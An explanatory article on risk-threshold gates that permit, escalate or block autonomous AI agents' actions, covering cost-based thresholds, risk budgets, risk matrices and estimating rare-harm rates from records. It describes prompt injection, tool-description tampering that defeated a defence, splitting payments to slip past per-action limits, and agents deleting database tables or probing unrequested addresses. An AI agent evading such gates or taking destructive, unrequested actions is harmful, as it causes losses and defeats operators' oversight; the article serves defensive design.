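# Risk thresholds for the actions of autonomous AI agents, and the limits of risk estimates for new tasks

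## What a risk-threshold rule is

A risk-threshold rule lets an autonomous AI agent carry out an action only if the action's estimated risk is at or below a level that the operator set beforehand. When the estimate is higher, a check outside the agent stops the action or passes it to a person. Nuclear engineers, statisticians and computer-security researchers each developed a version of this idea before AI agents existed.

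An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps with software tools without a person directing each one. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only when somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own answer. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) lists actions such as changing a database, issuing a refund, releasing a payment, sending a legal email and booking a flight. Once such a step has taken effect, the software that runs the agent cannot reverse it on its own.

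Ordinary programs also move money and delete files, but their programmers decided in advance when that would happen. In their design proposal *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) write that a conventional program follows the instructions in its code, while an agent decides some of its steps as it runs. In one of their examples, an agent asked only to investigate a failed software deployment may open network connections, use stored credentials and change a configuration. The person who made the request approved none of those steps and may not have foreseen them, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take without permission.

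*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains why an employee's login is a poor fit for an AI agent. Companies often give their staff permissions broad enough to allow serious harm. They can tolerate this because most employees act in good faith, audits and punishment deter many of the others, and a person can do only a limited amount in an hour. An agent works much faster, and punishment does not deter it. It may also take steps that its permissions allow but that hardly any employee would take. Outsiders can steer it through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user.

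### The rule and its four parts

In one line, the rule is:

**Permit action *a* if R(*a*) ≤ τ; otherwise block it or escalate it.**

R(*a*) is the estimated risk of action *a*. The threshold, τ (tau), is the highest estimated risk at which an action may go ahead without further review. An action is one step the agent proposes that would change something outside it, so editing a customer's record counts but reading it does not. The gate, which applies the rule, is outside the agent so that an agent that has misread its task or is following an attacker's instructions does not decide whether its own actions go ahead.

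The rule first needs a definition of harm, because nobody can estimate the risk until someone has specified which outcomes the rule is meant to prevent. For refunds, the harm might be paying someone who was not owed a refund. A rude message to a customer is a different harm, and a record of wrong payments gives no information about it.

The next part is a risk estimator, which supplies the number. It can be a count from past records, a trained model or a panel of people. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a report by researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense, defines quantified risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50 is then a risk of 5 cents, and the same chance of losing $50,000 is a risk of $50. Cheng and colleagues conceded that nobody can determine either factor with certainty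 and that their probabilities were guesses. They argued that every decision to grant access is a guess about the future, and that a number at least makes the guess explicit. That is a fair argument for using numbers, but it doesn't show that any particular number is close to the truth.

The third part is the threshold, which is how much risk the operator will accept in return for the agent's work. A threshold of zero would in effect switch the agent off, because almost every action that changes something carries some risk.

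The fallback determines what happens to an action that does not pass. The simplest fallback is to block the action. Another is to escalate it, which means holding the action and passing it to a person or a stricter check. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent stays suspended until the higher authority answers. Many designs therefore have three verdicts, although the one-line rule seems to have two. The gate in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) can allow an action, require review or deny it. In a similar design by Cheng and colleagues, the system allows access below a "soft" boundary and refuses it above a "hard" one. Between the two, it allows access with precautions, such as closer auditing or running the software in isolation.

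Chen matches the fallback to the type of action. If the agent wants to overwrite data, the gate records what would change without applying it. It holds a large payment as a draft until a person signs it, and refers commitments to outside parties to a human operator. RATION, the system that Du and colleagues built, has a much milder fallback for some cases. When an agent exceeds the usual number of tool calls for its kind of task, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit by half. This avoids repeatedly interrupting legitimate work, but it leaves much to the judgement of the agent under suspicion. RATION blocks a call outright only when the call breaks an explicit instruction from the user or involves a tool that is not on the task's list.

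Working gates often mix the threshold with conditions that need no estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula:

Escalate if *p*(success) < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit.

Only the first condition depends on an estimate, so the other two still work when the estimate is worthless. The first condition also measures task success, which is slightly different from risk. For example, a refund that reaches a fraudster's account counts as a success even though it does harm.

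### Fixed lists and universal approval

The usual alternative is a fixed list of allowed and forbidden actions. A list needs no risk estimate, gives the same result every time, and can be read by an auditor before the agent runs. But somebody must foresee every situation. Cheng and colleagues described the resulting problem in organisations that handle secrets. The policy is either too rigid and keeps people from information they need, or it gives them near-blanket access. Staff then rely on exceptions outside the policy, which often need slow human approval and whose risk is hard to account for.

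The same thing happens with an agent that handles refunds. Leaving refunds off the list prevents the agent from doing much of its job, but including them lets fraudulent refunds through with the legitimate ones. The company can add conditions, such as a maximum amount or one refund per customer per month, but each helps only a little and makes the list longer. A series of permitted steps can also cause harm. Du and colleagues describe an attacker's log entry that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service down even though the rules allow each restart. A threshold on single actions has the same gap, so their system also keeps running totals for the whole task.

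Experiments with RATION give some support for the approach. On DTap, the hardest of four security benchmarks, RATION cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed. On the other three, it cut the share of successful attacks to 1.4% or less. Competing defences that were more secure often achieved this by restricting legitimate work. But RATION uses a list of permitted tools and fixed limits from the user's request as well as thresholds, so these figures are evidence for a mixture of fixed rules and thresholds.

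The other alternative is to have a person approve every action. The main drawback is time. Suppose a company's customer-service agent proposes 20,000 refunds, 4 of them harmful, and a reviewer spends one minute on each refund. The review takes about 333 hours, or about 83 hours per harmful refund. This assumes the reviewer catches all four, but someone who has just approved several thousand harmless refunds may well miss one.

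Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for software developers, says that treating all actions alike either slows work down or creates unnecessary risk. It sorts actions into levels: documentation edits run automatically, software dependency updates must pass automated checks, and infrastructure changes need a person's explicit approval. This is a risk-threshold rule with a very coarse scale, and many teams may never need a finer one.

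A threshold lets most harmless actions through, so reviewers can focus on the rest. But the company then depends on the risk estimate. Mistakes in an estimator can be harder to spot than mistakes in a list, which anyone can read, because a wrong estimate can still look plausible.

### Single actions and whole models

In AI governance, "threshold" can also mean a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards to a model or hold it back. One example is the ability to give real help to a weapons builder. The developer may test whether the model has reached this level before releasing it. That decision concerns the whole model and comes up a few times in its lifetime.

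The gate decides about one action at run time, perhaps thousands of times a day, and the circumstances matter a great deal. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents, therefore scores each action together with its context. Neither the gate nor the developer's limits on the model can replace the other, because a model well within those limits can still send a refund to the wrong person, and a gate that checks refunds does not measure what the same model could do with other tools.

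### Where the idea comes from

An early form of the rule in engineering is the limit line that F. R. Farmer proposed for nuclear reactors in 1967. The line sets the highest acceptable frequency for a radioactive release of a given size, and this frequency is lower for larger releases. *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety* (Beattie, 1975) calculates the highest risk to any individual member of the public from a reactor assumed to keep to Farmer's line. A known weakness of such a line is that it limits each accident sequence separately, so a plant with many possible sequences just under the line may still have a large total risk.

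The idea entered computer security in 2004, when JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the handling of classified information. In a proposal quoted in *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (Secrecy News, 2004), the panel said the government should state how many secret documents it can tolerate losing in a year, a number that must be above zero for any work to continue. The government should then share information more widely until risk reaches its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)". So the panel meant the threshold chiefly as a way to release more information.

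Cheng and colleagues turned this into bands on a risk scale three years later. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, an undated paper, added the requester's need as a second quantity, so troops under fire might receive a document even though the risk is above the normal limit. According to Du and colleagues, few organisations adopted any of this, perhaps because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people. There was therefore little experience of using the rule when it was applied to AI agents, although it had long been studied in theory.

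The reject option comes from statistics, and the engineer C. K. Chow analysed it in 1970. It lets a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories, decline to answer and leave the case to a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, with *c* below one half. The expected penalty for answering equals the probability of error, so the classifier should decline whenever that probability is greater than *c*. At *c* = 0.1, it declines every case with more than a 10% chance of error. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes clear that this rule solves the problem only when the true probabilities are known.

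### A customer-service agent with three kinds of action

The refund agent shows how much that condition matters. The company and all its figures are invented. The agent can issue refunds, change the bank details the company uses to pay a customer, and close accounts. It has a track record for the first two, meaning past actions of the same kind whose outcomes the company knows.

| Action | Past cases | Harmful cases | Share harmful |
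|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 20,000 | 4 | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| Change of bank details | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Closing an account | 0 | 0 | no figure |

Suppose the company looks only at the probability of harm, uses the share in the last column as its estimate, and sets the threshold at 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Refunds fall well below the threshold. Changes of bank details also pass, because their estimate is zero, which is below any threshold the company could choose. But that estimate comes from far fewer cases, and a single wrong change could send a customer's money to a thief. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 500, twice the threshold, 300 changes would still cause no harm more than half the time.

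Closing an account is a novel task, meaning that no past cases are similar enough to estimate its risk. The estimate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the gate has nothing to compare with the threshold. It then follows the default its developers chose.

Designers have chosen very different defaults for unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably predict the right answer for that kind of case, even after seeing many examples. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data. An account closure is a novel case, so under this approach the gate would hand it to a person. RATION instead lets a request that matches none of its known categories use every available tool, under the loosest limits that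 any category has. Only the user's explicit instructions still bind it as before.

In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a language model gives the gate a risk score for the task and a figure between 0 and 1 for its own uncertainty. In principle, the second figure would distinguish a low score based on good evidence from a low score based on none, although it is also only an estimate from the same model.

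The company therefore has to decide how much evidence an estimate needs before it is worth comparing with a threshold. It also has to decide what the gate should do when there is no evidence about an action, as with the first account closure.

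## Choosing what to score and where to set the threshold

Before the company gathers evidence, it has to decide what its estimate should cover. It could score each refund, all the refunds that one customer receives in a month, or everything the agent does between receiving a request and finishing it.

### One action, a sequence or a whole task

The single action is the obvious unit to score, because the gate must decide just before an action takes effect. But several actions that look harmless can add up to a harmful one. Chen tested this with a $500 refund, which the gate held back because it exceeded the remaining budget. When the same $500 came as ten $50 coupons, the gate let them all through because each was below the limit for small payments.

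Chen closed this gap by making the gate add up the payments to each customer over a rolling period and score the total. The gate also scores a whole bundle of payments before releasing any of them, since otherwise the first few coupons would go out before the total reached the limit. A fraudster with ten accounts might still get around a per-customer total, so the operator has to choose carefully which actions to count together.

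Harm can also build up without an attacker. Du and colleagues gave an agent 12 web tasks in which the page the user wanted returned a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 10 of the 12 runs, mostly by trying addresses the user had not asked for. A long series of such attempts amounts to probing somebody else's site, even if each attempt looks reasonable. With RATION, a defence that counts tool calls over the whole task, no run was unsafe, though 12 tasks is a small test.

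Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that regulation should apply to sequences of actions. He is concerned with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and argues that nobody can list in advance the conditions under which an ordinary action becomes dangerous. He therefore proposes capping the number of steps an agent may take before a person intervenes. If good evidence shows that all sequences of, say, 99 steps carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100. Such a cap is easy to enforce, but Osogami accepts that length does not directly measure risk. His argument also depends on danger not rising sharply from one length to the next, so regulators would need new evidence for every extension.

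When a task involves more than one agent, an agent can get around its own limits by delegating to another with wider permissions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that audits invoices and asks a specialist agent for help. In the paper's design, a delegated step inherits the caller's restrictions and can only have a smaller budget. The system intervened on 94.8% of the events that broke policy, and agents still completed 86.9% of tasks. Tripathi and colleagues measured this against their own policy rather than a public benchmark, so the figures show how well the system enforced its rules, not how much harm the rules prevented.

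The gate can check actions one at a time, comparing each with both a per-action limit and running totals. The totals should include delegated steps.

### How bad the harm would be

Besides the probability of harm, the operator needs to know how large the loss would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.

Organisations often combine these questions in one scale. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts the British National Health Service scale for a study of blood transfusions. The top level of the NHS scale covers death, irreversible health effects and effects on a large number of patients. A combined scale is convenient but hides differences that matter to an operator. A pricing error that costs 10,000 customers $5 each and a stolen payment that costs one customer $50,000 cause the same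 total loss. The company can repay the 10,000 customers fairly easily, but the one customer may lose a house while waiting to be repaid.

An error usually does less harm if it can be reversed. If the agent overwrites an address and the old one is still on file, the harm is mostly the few minutes it takes to restore it, provided someone notices before a parcel goes out. Chen's gate sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, reversible changes, destructive changes, small payments, large payments and commitments to outside parties. Overwriting a value that can be recovered is a reversible change, while deleting a database table is a destructive one. A payment that also commits an outside party goes in the last class, because the company can put a price on lost money but cannot cancel someone else's obligation on its own.

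The operator also has to decide how to combine probability and severity. It can limit their product, the expected loss, or it can limit the probability of serious harm and ignore smaller harms. The example below compares two invented actions under a limit of $2 on expected loss and a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of losing more than $10,000.

| Action | Probability of harm | Loss | Expected loss | Limit on expected loss | Limit on serious harm |
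|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual refund | 2% | $200 | $4 | Escalate | Permit |
| Change of bank details | 1 in 50,000 | $50,000 | $1 | Permit | Escalate |

The two limits lead to opposite decisions on both actions. A limit on expected loss suits small, frequent losses, which average out over thousands of cases. It suits rare disasters less well, because a company that goes bankrupt can't average its loss over later years. Tripathi and colleagues draw on work in risk management that puts avoiding ruin ahead of improving the average result. A limit on serious harm follows that priority, but it would allow any number of $9,000 losses. An operator can apply both limits and escalate any action that exceeds either.

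### Scores in place of probabilities

Many organisations avoid these numbers by using a risk matrix, a table that rates each combination of likelihood and severity, for example as low, medium or high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes risk matrices as the favoured tool when there is little or no data, which is usually the case when someone deploys a new agent.

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

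Vatanpour and colleagues explain the example behind that last claim, a matrix with two levels of frequency and two of severity. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 then has a frequency of 0.05. It gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A hazard with a severity and frequency of 0.375 each gets a low rating, although its risk is about 0.14, four times as much.

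Multiplying scores has a similar problem. Suppose likelihood and severity each have five levels, and each level is ten times the one below it. An action with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. The first action scores lower but has ten times the expected loss. The scores only put the levels in order, so multiplying them doesn't measure the amount of risk.

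Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry. The low category covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. The matrix still ranked the infections they had data for correctly, and they found reversals only after adding hypothetical cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. That is reasonable for a committee, which can discuss an odd rating, but a gate acts on the rating directly. An agent's actions also tend to fit the pattern Cox warned about, with many small payments and a few very damaging deletions.

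### Deriving the threshold from costs

The operator can work out a threshold from two costs, much as Chow did for a classifier that can decline to answer. Let *p* be the probability that an action causes harm, *L* the cost of that harm and *c* the cost of asking a person. If the gate permits the action, the company expects to lose *p* × *L*. If the gate escalates it, the company spends *c* and, assuming that the reviewer catches the problem, loses nothing else. It should therefore permit the action when

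***p* × *L* ≤ *c*, which is the same as *p* ≤ *c* / *L*.**

Suppose a review costs the company $2. For a refund that would lose $500 if it went wrong, the threshold is 2 / 500, or 0.4%. For a change of bank details that could lose $50,000, it is 2 / 50,000, or 0.004%. The single threshold of 0.1% in the earlier example was four times stricter than necessary for these refunds and 25 times too loose for the bank details. The operator can set a separate probability limit for each type of action or, more simply, one $2 limit on expected loss for all of them.

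At the 0.02% rate in the company's records, a refund has an expected loss of 10 cents, well below the cost of a review. The company's 300 past changes of bank details are far too few to show whether it meets its limit of 1 in 25,000.

If reviewers catch only 80% of the harmful actions, each review prevents less harm, so the refund threshold rises from 0.4% to 0.5% and fewer refunds are sent for review. The cost of asking also includes more than wages, because a customer who waits two days for a legitimate refund may leave. If that adds $8, *c* becomes $10 and the original threshold rises from 0.4% to 2%.

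Chen similarly penalized wrongly refused requests, as well as wrong payments, in a simulated refund service. Without the penalty for refusals, a gate that blocked everything would look safest.

*L* is usually the least certain figure. A company can count the money it would lose but may leave out its customers' losses, which makes the threshold too loose. Who has the authority to set the number and whose losses they must include are partly legal questions.

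### How small risks add up

Like Farmer's limit line for reactors, a threshold on single actions does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% probability of causing harm. Every action meets a threshold of 0.1%, but the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. To keep that probability at 1%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 1 in 100,000 per action.

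Agents' actions are often not independent, because the same faulty instruction or software bug can affect all of them. In an extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that a shared fault makes all 1,000 actions harmful, and otherwise none of them is. The expected number of harmful actions is one, the same as if each action independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The probability of any harm is only 0.1%, but a company that can absorb an occasional wrong refund may not survive 1,000 of them in one afternoon.

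The alternative is to set a risk budget for a period. The gate adds up the estimated risk of the actions it has permitted and escalates further ones when the total reaches a limit. The estimates must be in units that can be added, such as dollars. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that users of a risk matrix cannot say how many low risks equal a medium one. Matrix ratings therefore cannot be used for a budget.

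By the cost formula, a budget can waste money on reviews. Suppose the company allows $100 of expected loss a month and each refund uses 10 cents. The budget then covers 1,000 refunds, and the gate escalates the next one although it is no riskier than the rest. If 20,000 requests arrive, reviewers have to check 19,000 of them, at a cost of $38,000, to avoid an expected loss of $1,900.

It may still be worth doing if the estimate of 10 cents could be badly wrong or a shared fault could spread quickly, because the budget limits how much the agent can do before a person checks. A larger budget, or a limit on refunds per hour, would give some of this protection more cheaply. The operator should also keep the limit on single actions, since a budget alone would let the agent use the whole month's budget on one risky action.

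### The reserve budget in "Insuring Every Action"

Chen's system uses a budget of this kind, modelled on insurance. For each proposed action, the gate estimates how much more loss it could cause than a safe default, such as saving a large payment as a draft. This estimate plus a safety margin is the action's reserve. If the reserve fits in the remaining budget, the gate deducts it and issues a permission valid only for that action. Before carrying out the action, the system checks that neither the action nor the relevant data has changed since the gate calculated the reserve. The agent never holds the passwords for the database or the payment service.

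The gate deducts each action's reserve from the budget, rather than the actual loss. An action with a reserve of $100 uses up $100 even if nothing goes wrong, with no refund afterward. The budget therefore runs out sooner than it would if the gate deducted only actual losses.

In return, Chen can prove a limit on the total loss. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence over 100 actions. Each reserve must then cover its action's loss with a probability of at least 99.95%. The chance that any of the 100 reserves falls short is at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%, so the total loss stays within the total reserve with at least 95% probability. The actions don't have to be independent for this to hold, but every reserve must be as reliable as claimed. Chen left a test of that reliability on unseen cases for later work.

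The refund simulation most directly compares a budget with a fixed limit on single actions. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the gate let through, weighted by importance.

| Rule | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed limit per action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
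| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the gate released slightly more authority than the fixed limit, with about half the loss. That is encouraging, but the simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen invented the loss figures. The test also compared the gate with only one fixed limit, and a better-chosen limit might have done better.

A budget that is too large can allow destructive actions, as a test on a database showed. Chen recorded 360 runs by three language models and replayed them under different budgets. A budget of 5,250 led to no loss. A budget of 6,500 was large enough to let the agent delete a table, and it carried out the destructive action in 53% of runs. The average loss was $947, not far below the loss of about $1,075 without a gate.

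Chen also ran the models live on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented all losses in all 30 runs. But the damaging actions needed reserves of more than 5,000, so none could pass. The result shows that the gate reliably enforces a low limit, but not that it can tell good actions from bad ones. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted a table in all five runs of one task, and the third did so in two of its five runs.

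Chen found no budget that suited every kind of work, so an operator can't reuse one task's budget for another. Releasing half of the agent's authority took a budget of 289 in the refund simulation and 6,457 in the database test.

### The cumulative limits in RATION

For each task, RATION counts all tool calls, the calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. It does not assign a numerical value to harm. Du and colleagues set a limit for each count at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks, so about one harmless run in 20 would exceed a given limit. The system also enforces limits that the user states, such as "send at most three emails".

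RATION raises the limits taken from past runs by half at each intervention, but it does not raise the totals that the user states. A limit of 20 calls becomes 30 after the first intervention, 45 after the second and about 101 after the fourth, so a persistent agent can go far beyond its starting limit.

Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another to see which mattered. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDyn and on the telecommunications part of DTap, two of their four benchmarks.

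| Controls in use | DTap (telecoms) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also the user's totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also totals from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from limits the user had stated, which need no risk estimate. The totals from past runs helped on AgentDyn but stopped no further attacks on DTap. The share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack also fell from 63.6% to 57.3% when these totals were used, although the margin of error was about four points.

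Du and colleagues also tried setting the threshold at the 80th percentile and at the highest recorded value, and the share of successful attacks changed by less than half a percentage point on either benchmark. The change may have been small because the other controls had already stopped most attacks.

Attackers did better when they could study RATION and refine their instructions over up to 200 attempts per task. On the DTap telecoms tasks, two such methods had success rates of 12.0% and 15.7%. They worked by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, and RATION was designed on the assumption that those descriptions were trustworthy. Both rates fell to 1.2% after Du and colleagues protected the descriptions.

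More fundamentally, counting activity doesn't measure severity. A payment to a thief is a single tool call, and it passes unless the user named the recipient or set a maximum amount. An operator mainly worried about rare, expensive mistakes also needs a measure of severity, such as Chen's reserves.

### When to prohibit an action outright

Some actions are better forbidden than scored. When the possible loss is very large, the cost formula gives a threshold that nobody can check. If an action could cost $50 million and a review costs $2, the highest acceptable probability is 1 in 25 million, and no company has the records to support such an estimate. Forbidding the action gives up only the benefit of the agent's legitimate uses of it. An agent that tidies old records may never need to delete a whole table, and a person can do it in the rare cases that require it. In Chen's database test,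 a ban on deleting tables would have stopped the most destructive action at every budget. Osogami likewise wants inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, to be unavailable to an agent, and the cap on steps to apply to the rest.

Chen's design is inconsistent with his own claim that the reversal of an obligation to an outside party "cannot be priced at any budget". The gate still gives such commitments a reserve, and in a replay of airline tasks it let the agent make bookings once the budget rose to 750. This is probably the right result for a flight that the customer asked for, but a larger budget is no reason to allow a commitment that nobody can undo or compensate for.

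Prohibitions work badly for actions that are usually harmless and often necessary. Tool Filter, a defence that Du and colleagues compared with RATION, restricts the tools available to an agent. On DTap, it cut the share of successful attacks to 11.2%, compared with 16.5% for RATION. However, it also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 65.7% to 27.3%, compared with 69.1% for RATION. On AgentDyn, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agents completed no tasks.

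A ban must also cover an action's effect, not just its name. In one of Chen's tests, a gate treated a raw database command containing an instruction to delete a table as an ordinary outside commitment. The gate gave it a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000 and let it run. A ban on the tool called "delete table" would have missed it too. Chen changed the gate to classify commands by what they would do, but the fix covers only the command patterns in his test. If the operator cannot recognise every route to a forbidden result, it is safer to withhold the general-purpose tool or give the agent an account without permission to delete tables.

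## Estimating risk from past records

If the operator has not forbidden an action, the gate needs an estimate of its risk. The simplest way to estimate this is to count how often similar actions have caused harm. Counting requires no model of how the agent works, and anyone can check the arithmetic. However, estimating the risk of rare harms this way requires a very long record.

### Counting harms and actions

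The company first chooses a reference class, the group of past cases it will treat as comparable to the new action. For a refund, the obvious class is every refund the agent has issued. The company then divides the number of harmful cases by the total, which gives the earlier figure of 4 in 20,000, or 0.02%.

Luck has a large effect on a count as small as four, so the company should also put an interval on the rate. The exact 95% interval for these refunds is about 0.005% to 0.05%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 20,000 refunds would include four or more harmful ones only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, they would include four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The refund threshold of 0.4% is roughly eight times the upper end, so refunds pass comfortably.

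This calculation assumes that the harmful refunds were independent. If a single fraudster obtained all four, the company has seen only one incident. If every such incident involves four refunds, the upper end of the range rises to about 0.11%, which is still below the threshold but by a much smaller margin.

The choice of class can matter more than the interval. Suppose 1,000 of the refunds, including three of the four harmful ones, went to accounts less than a month old. The rate for new accounts is then 0.3%, with an upper end near 0.9%, while the rate for older accounts is about 0.005%. The pooled rate of 0.02% is wrong for both groups and hides that refunds to new accounts may exceed the threshold.

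Narrower classes contain fewer cases, however, so their intervals are wider. Also, if the company divides 20,000 refunds by account age, product, city and day of the week, some small group will look dangerous by chance. The company should choose the classes before it looks at the harms, and have a reason to expect the groups to differ. New accounts are a reasonable choice because a fraudster can easily open one.

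### A record with no harm

For the 300 harmless changes of bank details, the company needs to know how high the true rate could be without making such a clean record surprising. If each change has a probability *p* of causing harm, the probability that *n* changes all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

**(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.**

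Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean changes, the upper limit is 3 / 300, or 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 clean changes would happen at most about one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

The upper limit of 1% is 250 times the 0.004% threshold for bank details, so the record doesn't show that the agent meets the threshold. To show that, the agent would need to make about 75,000 changes with no harm. At 300 changes a year, that would take 250 years. A single harmful change would raise the requirement to about 119,000 changes. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% would raise it to about 115,000, even with no harmful changes.

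The same rule gives a quick idea of which thresholds a record can ever support. A threshold of 0.4% needs 750 clean cases, which a busy agent could complete in a few days. The limit of 1 in 25 million, for the action that could cost $50 million, would need 75 million clean cases.

### Adding a prior

The company may know something about bank-detail changes before it counts any. Human staff may have made the same changes for years, or the software may require the customer to confirm each one by phone. The beta-binomial estimate combines this knowledge with the count. The company expresses its earlier belief, the prior, as an imaginary record of *a* harmful cases and *b* harmless ones. After *k* harms in *n* real cases, the estimated probability of harm is

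**(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).**

With no real cases, this is the prior. As the real record grows, the prior matters less. The table applies three priors to the two records.

| Prior | Refunds (4 in 20,000) | Bank details (0 in 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful case in 2 | 0.025% | 0.33% |
| 1 harmful case in 10,000 | 0.017% | 0.0097% |
| 1 harmful case in 50,000 | 0.007% | 0.0020% |
| *Threshold* | *0.4%* | *0.004%* |

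Refunds pass with every prior, but whether changes to bank details pass depends on which prior is used. The expected loss per change is about $166 with the first prior and $1 with the last, although both use the same 300 real cases. A company that wants to let these changes through can choose an optimistic prior, and the result will look like a calculation from data.

The first prior treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. That is too pessimistic for most ordinary software, but it shows how little a short clean record proves. After 300 clean changes, this prior gives a probability of 301/601, or about one half, that the next 300 will also be clean.

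Some judgement is unavoidable. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that expert opinion will keep an important role because people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is unrealistic to begin from complete ignorance about a driverless car, since nobody builds one without taking precautions. But the writer adds that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. The company should therefore write down its prior and the reasons for it before it sees the results, and check whether a more pessimistic prior would change the decision.

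It must also decide whether to compare the threshold with the estimate or with an upper limit. The cost formula needs the average probability, which the beta-binomial estimate gives. An upper limit is stricter. With the most optimistic prior in the table, the estimate for bank details is 0.002%, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.006%, so a gate that used the upper limit would still escalate. For a new agent the upper limit is the safer choice because the prior may well be wrong, though it leads to some unnecessary reviews.

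### How long a record rare harms need

Engineers met the same difficulty with cars and aircraft software. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. They used the exact form of the rule of three:

***n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)**

Here *n* is the number of miles without a failure, *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

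That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. The precision of a rate depends on the number of harmful events, and at 95% confidence, 20% precision requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would take even longer because it would have to drive more miles to reach 96 deaths.

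By the same formula, the company would need a record of about 480,000 refunds, 96 of them harmful, to know its rate to within 20%. It doesn't need that much precision, because the rate is so far below the threshold that a rough interval is enough to show it. The length of record an operator needs depends on how low the threshold is and how close the true rate is to it.

Risk thresholds are extremely low for software on which lives depend. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center, concludes that statistical testing cannot in practice show that software meets such thresholds, because it would take far too much testing. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, the rule of three gives a requirement of 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The paper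 also examines models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and finds that these models still require too much testing.

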